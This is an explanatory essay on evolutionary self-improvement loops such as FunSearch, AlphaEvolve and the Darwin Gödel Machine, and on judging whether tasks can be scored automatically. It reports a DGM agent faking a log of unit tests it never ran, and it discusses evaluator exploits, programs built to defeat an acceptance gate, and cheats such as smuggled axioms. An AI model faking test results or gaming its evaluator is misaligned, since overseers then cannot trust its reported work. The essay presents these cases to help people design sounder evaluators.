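# Extending evolutionary self-improvement from coding to mathematics, optimisation and other automatically scored tasks

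## How a self-improvement loop works and why coding came first

An evolutionary self-improvement loop is a search procedure that improves computer programs by trial and selection. A language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) rewrites an existing program, an automatic procedure runs and scores the new version, and the loop keeps the result as a starting point for further rewrites. The loop is called evolutionary because it resembles natural selection, with the language model introducing variation and the scores determining what is selected.

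Google DeepMind published FunSearch, an influential early loop of this kind, in December 2023 and a larger successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Both search for solutions to a stated problem, such as a faster algorithm. Also in May 2025, a group from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI applied the loop to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to fix and extend software. In the group's system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the agents rewrite their own code. Several later self-rewriting systems build on DGM.

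### One turn of the loop

The user supplies a first program, which can be crude, and an evaluator, the procedure that runs a candidate and returns its score. A candidate is whatever the loop submits for scoring: a program, a proof, a construction or an agent. The archive is the stored collection of earlier candidates with their scores. At the start it holds only the first program. Each turn then goes like this:

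1. The loop draws a parent from the archive, with better odds for candidates that scored well.
2. It puts the parent's code into a prompt, often with scores, error logs or the code of other good candidates, and asks a language model for an improved version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
4. If the new version works at all, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the loop throws it away.

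The control code contains little else. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) prints its version in six lines. The effort goes into writing the evaluator and the prompts.

FunSearch's best-known problem is how large a cap set can be. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid where every coordinate takes one of three values, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) had a model rewrite a short function that gives each point a priority, rather than asking it for a large cap set directly. A fixed piece of code then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and the evaluator counts the points in the finished set. The loop started with a function that gave every point the same priority and improved on it.

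Such a scheme can work even when the model is wrong nearly all the time. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from a model that its designers had picked for speed over quality, and a bad function wasted only a little computing time. The method suits problems that are hard to solve but, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues put it, "easy to evaluate".

The loop keeps an archive, not just the best program so far, because the best program may be a dead end that no small rewrite improves, while a slightly worse one can still be improved. To avoid getting stuck, FunSearch splits its archive into "islands" that evolve separately. From time to time it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a good program on a surviving island.

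### Evolving a solution or evolving the agent

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the candidate is an answer to the user's problem or a program that produces one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as two components, a generator that mutates the better programs and an evaluator that the user typically provides. Only the programs evolve, so when the run ends, the user has the best program found, but the generator is no better at proposing rewrites.

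AlphaEvolve scaled up FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language, needs only thousands of samples, and can use evaluations that run for hours. It has improved on known results in mathematics, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses from chip design to electricity grids.

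DGM instead evolves the code around a language model and leaves the model frozen. This code includes the prompts, the tools the model can call, and the order in which it tries things. The model and the code together form an agent. A task agent solves the target task, and the evaluator scores its performance. A meta agent proposes changes to agents. In DGM, the same coding agent plays both roles, so each change to it also changes the agent that writes the next change.

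Evolving solutions and evolving agents overlap slightly. AlphaEvolve can evolve some of its own prompt instructions in a separate database. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), one of the system's solutions also cut the training time of Gemini, the model family AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%. AlphaEvolve benefits from that gain only when a newly trained model replaces the old one, whereas in DGM a change to the agent can have an effect on the next turn.

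### From proof to benchmark scores

DGM is partly named after the hypothetical machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), which may rewrite any part of its own code. That machine's requirement for accepting a change is far stricter than DGM's, because it must first prove that the rewrite helps.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

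u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's lifetime, and E is the expected value given the current state. The proof searcher tests pairs of possible rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code unchanged. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace all of its code, including the proof searcher.

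A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching, so the utility of leaving it alone already includes any better rewrite the machine would find later. A rewrite that passes the comparison is therefore better than waiting, as well as better than the present code. This let Schmidhuber show that such changes are globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's theorem guarantees that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and a real machine also has limited time and memory. An agent built on a language model has no hope of meeting the proof requirement. Even a tool that runs tests may not help a coding agent, because, as *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out, a tool tuned for one set-up may confuse an agent in another.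 Nobody can prove in advance whether the tool will help, so it has to be tried.

So DGM tests each change on a benchmark, a fixed list of tasks with a set scoring method, instead of proving that the change helps. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which presents a later system in the same line, describes this as "replacing proof search with archive search over observed utility". Testing is feasible, but it gives up the guarantee that a proof would provide, because a good score only shows how the system did on those tasks in that run. The search can also get stuck in local dead ends, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues give for keeping an archive.

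### How DGM works

DGM begins with one deliberately simple agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. On each turn, the loop samples a parent and, usually, one task that the parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of the failed attempt, the parent's code and the results of the hidden tests, then proposes one improvement, written as a software issue. It is instructed to propose something that would help with coding in general, not a fix for that task. The parent then implements the proposal in its own code to produce the child.

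Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that in the runs on SWE-bench, one of DGM's two benchmarks, some turns start from a goal the designers wrote, such as "solve empty patches", instead of a failed task. Either way, each edit is based on little evidence. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which proposes a successor to DGM, notes that self-modifying agents typically base each edit on one agent's single attempt at one task.

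Scoring every child on every task would cost too much, so DGM tests them in stages. It first tests each child on 10 tasks, then tests those that do well enough on 50 more. On SWE-bench, it tests the strongest on 200 tasks in total. Any child that can still edit a codebase enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent. Agents cannot rewrite the archive's rules, the method for sampling parents or the evaluator.

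### Drawing a parent

The rule for drawing parents has to favour good agents without returning to the same one every time. *Hyperagents*, a follow-up that lets the loop rewrite the meta agent too, prints a version in its appendix that carries over easily to other tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, compute a weight for each agent in the archive:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

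Here, a is the agent's score on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the mean of the three highest scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children the agent already has. The left-hand factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when a equals m. The 10 sets its steepness. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

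An example archive holds three agents that score 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 and have 4, 0 and 1 children, respectively. The mean score of the top three is 0.50.

| Score | Children | Sigmoid | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.731 | 0.146 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 64% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 17% |

The best agent already has four children, so the second-best, which has none, has more than half the chance of being chosen. If none of the three had children, their chances would be 49%, 33% and 18%, from best to worst. The middle agent's advantage shrinks once it has a child, because its weight halves to 0.25 and its chance falls to 47%, even before the new agent is counted. No agent's chance ever reaches zero.

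DGM's original rule is nearly the same, but it fixes the midpoint m at 0.5 and leaves out agents with perfect scores. This makes no difference in the example above, but it matters once all the agents in an archive score well above 0.5. For agents at 0.80 and 0.90, the fixed midpoint gives nearly equal sigmoids of 0.95 and 0.98, while a moving midpoint of 0.85 gives 0.38 and 0.62.

Anyone who uses the rule in another domain should check the scale of the scores first. A steepness of 10 suits success rates that differ by about a tenth. If the score is the size of a cap set and two candidates score 490 and 512, the sigmoid is practically 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so the loop almost never selects a candidate below the midpoint. If good candidates differ by only 0.001, the sigmoid gives them nearly the same value, so the rule barely favours the better ones.

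### DGM's results on coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 80 turns on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent tries to resolve real issues from open-source Python projects. They used its "Verified" subset, which contains tasks that people had checked were solvable. Polyglot has programming tasks in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the self-editing for both benchmarks. It also worked on the SWE-bench tasks, while the cheaper o3-mini worked on the Polyglot ones.

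They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In one comparison, the starting agent made every edit, so the editor did not improve along with the agents. In another, they kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent. In the last, they removed the archive, and each working child replaced its parent.

| Run | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
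| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These percentages come from the subsets of tasks that the loop used to score its agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the loop had not used, the gain was smaller but still large, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The edits are ones a competent engineer would make. The agent gained a way to view part of a file by line number and to replace a string without rewriting the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task, having a model pick the best, and taking earlier attempts into account. Many of these edits also helped with a different model and on a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the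 starting agent. The same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%.

The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored worse than their own parents, a route that an archive makes possible. The collapse without an archive is harder to interpret, because that loop keeps no earlier agents and also has no selection. Every working child replaces its parent, even when it scores worse. The greedy run, where the best agent is always the parent, is a cleaner test of whether branching from lower-scoring agents helps. The full method beats the greedy run by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, compared with 27 and 24 for the run without an archive.

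SWE-bench gives only weak evidence that self-editing helps, although the full DGM scored 50% there and the version with a fixed editor scored 39%. The public logs hold one run per condition, and luck plays a large part in a search of 80 turns. Rong He simulated the runs with edits whose true effect averaged zero, using the spread and noise measured in the real runs. The best score fell between 37% and 65% in nine out of ten simulated DGM runs, and between 31% and 59% with the fixed editor, so luck alone could produce an 11-point gap. The full DGM also cost more to run, at about $22,000 compared with about $10,000 for either the fixed editor or the run with no archive. Polyglot gives better evidence. Three DGM runs there averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the fixed editor's 28%.

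Later systems have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task SWE-bench subset, and 93.3% on Polyglot. These systems used different language models, so the scores are weak evidence of which loop is better. The same survey lists a rise from 17% to 53% for a separate project, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Together, these results suggest that DGM's gains were not peculiar to one codebase.

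### What coding offers that other tasks may not

Software comes with tests that specify what a correct fix must do, and a machine can run them at any time without human judgment. Scoring therefore takes little human effort, though it can be expensive. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 60 tasks at about $350 on SWE-bench with Claude and about $5 on Polyglot with o3-mini. The score is also hard to fake, provided the evaluator runs the tests itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports cases where an agent wrote a fake log of passing unit tests that it had never run. The log then misled the agent about its own work, but it had no effect on the benchmark's separate tests.

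Coding has another advantage that applies only to loops that evolve agents. Both the task and the work of improving the agent consist of editing code, so an agent that gets better at the task should also get better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a "key assumption" of their design. If it holds, gains can compound, and a single benchmark score measures both skills.

The evidence that it holds even in coding is mixed. One result in its favour is that 51.3% of the children in DGM's SWE-bench run could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. But the share was also 32.5% in the run with no archive, where agents edited themselves too, so self-editing cannot be the whole explanation. Rong He examined the edits individually and found that better parents did not make better edits. The slope was slightly negative, with an interval that included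 zero. A typical edit in that run repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6.

Edits also showed no clear tendency to fix the failures that prompted them. Across 145 edits from six runs, the child solved the task that had prompted the edit 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time, a difference well within chance. Compounding is still possible, because the edits were meant to be general and a sample of this size would miss small effects. But selection among hit-and-miss edits could by itself explain the rise in DGM's SWE-bench scores. So far, self-editing has visibly reduced how often children are broken, but it has not visibly improved the ideas behind the edits.

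Outside coding, an agent that gets better at its task may not get better at editing its own code, even when the task can be scored automatically. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to write better poems, which does not teach it to modify its own code. They also ran the original DGM on two tasks that a machine can score: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour as it learns. On held-out tasks, which the loop never used for proposing or selecting candidates, the median score over five runs was 0.0 for both.

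Those zeros are partly due to DGM's diagnosis step, which is designed to improve a coding agent and so gives poor guidance for an agent that judges papers. When the researchers rewrote that step by hand for each task, the medians rose to 0.59 and 0.348. So a loop can still improve a task agent without the overlap, but there is no longer the same reason to expect a better task agent to be a better editor too. In this case, people had to adapt the editing process themselves.

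A loop that evolves solutions never had this advantage, so it does not lose it outside coding. A better cap-set function does not edit code, and the model that proposes the next function stays frozen. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve rely only on the score, so they could start in mathematics and algorithm design, where a program can check the answer.

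## Deciding whether a task can be scored automatically

A loop keeps or discards candidates by their scores, so a task suits a loop only if a program can score its candidates well. Published results are consistent with this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that self-improving systems rely on, from proof checkers at the top to a model's confidence in its own answer at the bottom. Systems nearer the top had shown stronger improvement. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.75 between how hard a domain is to check, on a five-step scale, and how many self-improvement loops researchers have closed in it. Neither finding proves that easy checking causes success, since researchers also prefer to work where results are easy to measure.

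### Properties of a usable score

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, listed five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable checking: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the result tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
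5. Continuous reward: the result ranks solutions by degree.

Wei was writing about reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, but gave AlphaEvolve as perhaps the best public example of the principle. AlphaEvolve handles problems such as fitting 11 unit hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. This problem has all five properties.

An evolutionary loop also needs a score that resists exploits, which are candidates that score well through a gap in the evaluator without doing the intended task. If the result has to work on new cases, the score must also predict how well it will do on them.

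When people disagree about what counts as good, the loop optimises for whichever opinion the evaluator encodes. If the evaluator is based on one editor's taste, scores can rise steadily even if another editor would see no improvement.

The number of candidates a loop can try depends on how long each check takes and how many checks can run in parallel. One machine can check 8,640 candidates a day if each check takes ten seconds, but only four if each takes six hours. At four a day, the 80 turns of a DGM run would take 20 days. Even at ten seconds each, FunSearch's million samples would take one machine almost four months. Many machines could share that work, but adding computers doesn't help if every check needs the same robot arm.

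*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) works out what a loose fit between score and quality costs in the simplest kind of selection, where a program generates N candidates and keeps the top scorer. If scores and quality both follow a normal distribution and have correlation ρ, then

expected gain = ρ × E[max of N]

where E[max of N] is the gain that a perfect evaluator would deliver. In a simulation with ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the gain was 50.2% of the perfect evaluator's. Repeated measurement can raise ρ if the errors are random, but it does nothing about an error that is the same every time.

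A pass-or-fail score often can't guide the search, because if every early candidate fails, the loop has no basis for choosing one parent over another. One problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* asks for cylinders arranged so that every pair touches. Scoring arrangements by the distances between cylinders led to faster and more successful searches than the obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch. Averaging also works, as Wei points out. A single coding task is either solved or not, but DGM gets a graded score by averaging over dozens of them.

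Exploits do more harm in a loop than in a one-off check, because they enter the archive with high scores and become parents. Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve found exploits when the evaluator tested a condition such as positivity only at sample points, since a function can pass that test and still be negative between them. Even a small error rate can fill the archive with mostly false improvements. If one candidate in 1,000 is a real improvement and the evaluator wrongly accepts 1% of the others, about ten false improvements enter the archive for every real one.

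*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how a weak evaluator in automated proof search lets false lemmas accumulate until they ruin the run. Its remedy is an evaluator that rejects as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the chance of rejecting a valid one below a small tolerance τ. This is the right trade-off for most loops because wrongly rejecting a candidate wastes one sample, whereas wrongly accepting one can cause errors in every turn that builds on it.

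Whether a result must work on new cases depends on what the loop is producing. The hexagon packing solves a single problem, so the loop can overfit to that problem without harm, which Wei sums up as "train=test". But a scheduling program has to handle next month's orders. *CVEvolve* (2026), which presents a system for evolving scientific image-processing programs, warns that a search driven by a metric over-optimises to its development data unless there is a held-out test. Without one, the score can keep rising after real performance has stopped improving.

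### Four groups of tasks

A program can check constructions and formal proofs exactly by comparing each candidate with the definition of a solution. Formal proofs are written in a language such as Lean, whose checker confirms every step.

Other tasks are scored by a measured quantity, such as the runtime of a program or the cost of a schedule, which means little unless the measurement conditions are fixed. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) specifies these conditions in detail in its instructions to the agents. Each round runs 60 problem instances 10 times each, with fixed random seeds, at most one logical processor per solve, and a time limit that grows with the size of the instance. Agents must freeze a candidate before its evaluation starts. The required 50 rounds come to 30,000 solves.

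For essays and peer review, the score is a proxy for human judgement. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that selecting with an approximate judge raises the expected quality of the output but cannot guarantee that it is correct. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* is more pessimistic, arguing that human raters, learned reward models and model judges all fail under enough optimisation pressure. It cites experiments from 2023 in which the learned score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell. The two positions are compatible, since picking the best of a few drafts is fairly safe even though a long run against the same judge is not.

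Laboratory experiments and large training runs have delayed outcomes. The result may be clear when it arrives, but that can take years. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but years to test. An evolutionary loop for such tasks has to select candidates on an earlier signal that is easier to obtain, usually with staged evaluation.

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume a carefully built evaluator.

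| Task | Source of score | Agreed goal | Fast | Parallel | Low noise | Graded | Resists exploits | Predicts new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 11 hexagons | Exact check | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | not needed |
| Proving a stated lemma in Lean | Exact check | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | not needed |
| Fixing software issues | Exact check against tests | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly |
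| Speeding up a numerical routine | Measured quantity | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Cutting the cost of factory schedules | Measured quantity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| Predicting conference decisions on papers | Record of human judgement | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Improving a literature review | Human judgement | no | partly | yes | no | partly | no | partly |
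| Finding a new material | Delayed outcome | yes | no | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Improving a large training run | Delayed outcome | yes | no | no | partly | yes | partly | partly |

Some weaknesses in the table are easier to repair than others. A better evaluator can close an exploit, splitting a lemma into smaller ones makes its score more graded, and spending more money makes scoring faster, up to a point. But engineering cannot produce agreement about what makes a good literature review, so the person who sets up the loop has to choose a narrower goal that people agree on.

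### What a passing check establishes

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim a researcher wants to make, the artefact the computer runs, and the verdict it returns. A reliable tool guarantees only that the verdict is right about the artefact, which may still be a poor match for the claim.

Even a perfect match may prove less than the user hoped. If a program confirms that 11 hexagons fit inside a larger one without overlapping, the smallest possible side length for the larger hexagon is no longer than the one tested. Proving that no smaller hexagon would work requires an argument covering every possible arrangement, which no collection of examples provides.

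An inequality from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* shows the same gap in numbers. The problem is to find the largest constant C for which every non-negative function f satisfies

max over t of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx ≥ C × (∫ f(x) dx)²

where t runs from −1/2 to 1/2 and the integral on the right runs from −1/4 to 1/4. Any single function puts a ceiling on C. Take f(x) = 1/√(2x + 1/2) between −1/4 and 1/4, and zero elsewhere. Its integral is 1 and the maximum on the left is π/2, so C cannot exceed about 1.571. Better functions had lowered the ceiling to 1.50992 before AlphaEvolve tried the problem. The best floor was 1.28, and that came from an argument about all functions at once. A loop that evolves functions can only lower the ceiling. Raising the floor would take a different search, with an evaluator that checks proofs or other certificates.

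Measurements also have limits, since a faster runtime on 60 instances establishes a speedup only for those instances on that machine. For each kind of evidence, Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, gives the claim it supports and a stronger one it does not. For example, results from a robotic laboratory may show that it made a target material to specification without showing that the material is new or ready for use.

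### Making a task checkable in advance

People can often do the hard part of checking once, before the run. *Rethinking Verifiability* (Kim) contrasts problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with test cases, with problems that need privileged information to check, such as an answer key. Checking the final answer to a competition problem is trivial if the key is available, but otherwise it is almost as hard as solving the problem.

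An answer key requires known answers, so it can score an agent on solved problems but not on open ones. It also doesn't check the reasoning, so an agent can get credit for a correct answer reached by a wrong method. When a question has many acceptable answers, the key may be incomplete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that language models are better at judging a given answer than at listing every acceptable one, and that their lists silently omit some. A loop scored against such a list would discard correct candidates without anyone noticing.

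Test suites miss cases that nobody thought to test. Eigner and colleagues cite a standard coding benchmark where a substantial share of the solutions previously counted as correct failed once researchers made the tests more thorough. Models can write the tests, but on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, *Veritas* (2026) found that model-written evaluators mainly rejected correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones. Wrong rejections do less harm to a self-improvement loop than wrong acceptances, unless the evaluator rejects exactly the unusual solutions that the loop was meant to find.

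It helps to test the evaluator before the loop starts. *VeriEvolve* (2026) builds evaluators for file and database tasks, then compares the end states left by strong and weak agents to find conditions the evaluators are missing. This step removed all three false acceptances that an outside check had exposed. The evaluators then stay frozen while the loop runs. When a requirement cannot be checked, *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) records it as a gap instead of adding an unsound check. This is a good rule for any loop, because an unsound check misdirects the search.

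A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended or that an accompanying written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and asked for a Lean version. The proof used a wrong factorisation, but the chatbot corrected it without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. One lemma in the written proof bounds m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. The Lean code still proves the main theorem, but it does not verify every step of the written proof.

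Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). So a person has to read the formal statement. In a loop this adds little work, because one careful reading before the run covers every candidate.

A simulator can replace a laboratory or a factory. Eigner and colleagues point out that its result applies only to the model that was run, and does not establish that the model, parameters and mesh are the ones the researcher stated. Even a model that matches the researcher's description exactly may differ from the real system. Candidates that benefit from a mismatch will score well, so the final test has to be run on the real system.

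This preparation can take hours or months. For the 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, setting up AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the same system for mathematical discovery, reports that it took many months of effort to find the hidden constraints and scoring that led to valid solutions. Some of the difference is probably because the 67 problems came from the mathematical literature, where much of the work of stating them precisely was already done.

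### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for automatic scoring depends on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and Sudoku is the usual example. In computer science, this idea corresponds to the belief that P ≠ NP, where NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. But because NP includes only those problems, P ≠ NP doesn't show how common they are.

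Checking an answer can be as hard as producing one, or harder. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is too hopeful about handing work to AI because Christiano expects checking to be easy in general. The essay argues that most household goods have flaws that buyers don't notice, even though fixing them would be worth the cost. In the discussion below it, Wentworth adds the examples of a contractor's C code, which may have hidden security holes, and a biology paper that doesn't contain enough information to show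 whether its result is right.

Commenters replied that Wentworth should have compared writing and checking objects of similar complexity, instead of comparing writing one simple object with the harder task of checking every possible object. Others replied that whoever delegates the work can choose tasks that are easy to check. That answers Wentworth's examples only where there is such a choice, and someone who needs a fridge still has to pick one. It is a strong reply for loops, however, because the user picks the task and the evaluator can reject anything it cannot check. For example, the evaluator does not have to solve the halting problem, because it can stop a candidate after 100 seconds and score it zero.

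The evidence from language models is encouraging but limited. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the share of steps they judged correctly was higher than the share they had got right. This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would score exactly its own solve rate. The result shows that the models could spot some of their errors, but it doesn't establish that they are reliable evaluators.

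Checking becomes harder when the proposer can adapt to the check. Consider an automatic gate that decides whether to replace the current agent with a new program and must always return an answer. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such gate can both accept every improvement and reject every non-improvement. Someone can build a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Adding randomness or hiding the gate's code does not remove this limit.

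The theorem covers the worst case, over programs of unlimited running time. If each candidate has a time limit T and the number of proposals is also limited, a search that tries every proposal regains both guarantees. The trick then fails because the search takes longer than T, so a candidate that runs it exceeds the time limit. But the guarantees then apply to the time-limited score, which can diverge from the real goal.

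Moser and colleagues construct an example with no adversary. An agent can initially solve all ten of its tasks but always exceeds the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough to finish one task in time but leaves it unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from ten to five. An occasional evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

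A language model in a loop rarely tries to fool the evaluator, but if one candidate in 10,000 does so by accident, selection will find it and breed from it. The form of the claim therefore matters, because it determines how much must be checked. Confirming that a packing fits takes one check, while confirming that no input breaks a program takes a check of every input, or a proof. Where possible, the candidate should include a proof that a small trusted program can check, so that mistakes by the proposer can only make the check fail. Requiring proofs excludes improvements that nobody can prove, as with the Gödel machine.

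### A decision procedure

These steps come before any work on the loop itself:

1. Write down, in one sentence, the claim that a successful run should support.
2. Identify what supplies the score: an exact check, a measurement, human judgement or a delayed outcome. If the claim covers all cases and the evaluator will try only some, narrow the claim or require a proof.
3. Give the evaluator good solutions, bad solutions and deliberate cheats. Do not start until it rejects the bad ones and the cheats.
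4. Multiply the time per check by the number of candidates, and see whether the budget covers it.
5. Score some slightly better and slightly worse candidates. If they all get the same score, look for a more graded one.
6. If the result must work on new cases, set some aside as a held-out set.

If a task fails at step 2 or 3 and no narrower claim is worth having, a person should keep making the selections.

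**Speeding up a numerical routine.** The claim might be that the new routine is faster and agrees with the old one to within a stated tolerance on the inputs a particular application uses. Tests can't establish agreement on all inputs. As the newsletter Computer Things explains, comparing two functions on a subset of inputs is only property testing, and by Rice's theorem no general procedure can decide whether any two programs always agree. The evaluator should reject routines that miss the tolerance and score the rest on runtime. The cheats to try at step 3 include a routine that has memorised the test inputs and one that sacrifices precision on inputs the tests don't cover. Fresh random inputs catch the first, and deliberately awkward ones help with the second. Checks are quick and the score is graded, so this task is ready for a loop once timings are stable enough to compare.

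**Proving a stated lemma.** The claim is that the lemma is true, and Lean scores it by checking the proof. Most of the human work is at step 2, where a mathematician confirms that the formal statement means the same thing as the lemma. Eigner and colleagues suggest changing one hypothesis at a time and rerunning the check. If the proof still passes without a hypothesis that ought to matter, the formal statement is worth rechecking.

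The obvious way to cheat is to assume the hard part as an axiom. *Small undecidable groups and unrecognizable 4-manifolds* (2026) shows what a thorough check involves. Its Lean proof is about 28,000 lines long and at an intermediate stage relied on five temporary axioms. An audit found that the finished version relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate tool, Comparator, also accepted it. Step 5 is the weak point, because a proof either passes or fails. Counting the assumptions still to be proved gives a rough grade, though the last assumption may be as hard to prove as the lemma itself. A loop is suitable here, but a failed run shows only that the loop found no proof.

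**Improving a literature review.** The criterion "the review is better" fails at step 2 because experts will disagree about it, but a program can check parts of a review. The system in *ResearchEVO* (2026) verifies every citation against an indexed database, and a program can also test whether a review covers a list of papers that experts chose beforehand. For open-ended answers, *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) combines a judge's ratings of correctness, completeness and clarity with fixed rules for length, structure and repeated phrases.

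A useful cheat for step 3 is a review full of real citations that do not support its sentences. Such a review passes the database check, and a hurried judge may pass it too. A loop is suitable for the narrower claim that the review cites real papers and covers the agreed list. For overall quality, the loop can propose drafts, but experts should choose between them without seeing the scores.

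## Choosing what the loop may rewrite

Once a task has a usable score, someone has to decide which code the loop may change. The narrowest choice is the solution itself. Wider choices are a program that searches for solutions, the loop's own search procedure, the task agent, and finally the meta agent that edits the agents. Researchers have widened the choice over time. *Dalek* (2026) briefly traces this history from prompts to workflows, then to the code around a model, and then to the optimiser's own code.

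Each step outward gives the loop more to improve but makes the score a less direct guide. A packing can be scored directly, but a change to the meta agent affects scores only through the agents that the meta agent later writes, so it takes many evaluations to find out whether the change helped.

| The loop rewrites | What is left after the run | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution | One answer | The model must write out every detail | Short answers |
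| A program that finds solutions | An answer and a program that may be reusable | Every evaluation runs a search | One hard problem with many numbers to tune |
| The search procedure too | The same, plus a search rule fitted to that run | Extra model calls, and little evidence about each rule | Long runs that stall |
| The task agent | An agent for new cases | Every evaluation covers many tasks | A steady supply of similar tasks |
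| The task agent and the meta agent | An agent, and an editor that may work elsewhere | The most computing, and the hardest gains to trace | Tasks where nobody can write good editing advice |

### A solution or a program that finds one

In the hexagon problem, a candidate could be a list of 33 numbers, with two coordinates and an angle for each of the 11 hexagons. This is the easiest kind of candidate to check, but a language model is bad at adjusting the ninth decimal place of a coordinate. If the candidate is a program, it can call a numerical optimiser to do this, and the model only has to choose a good approach.

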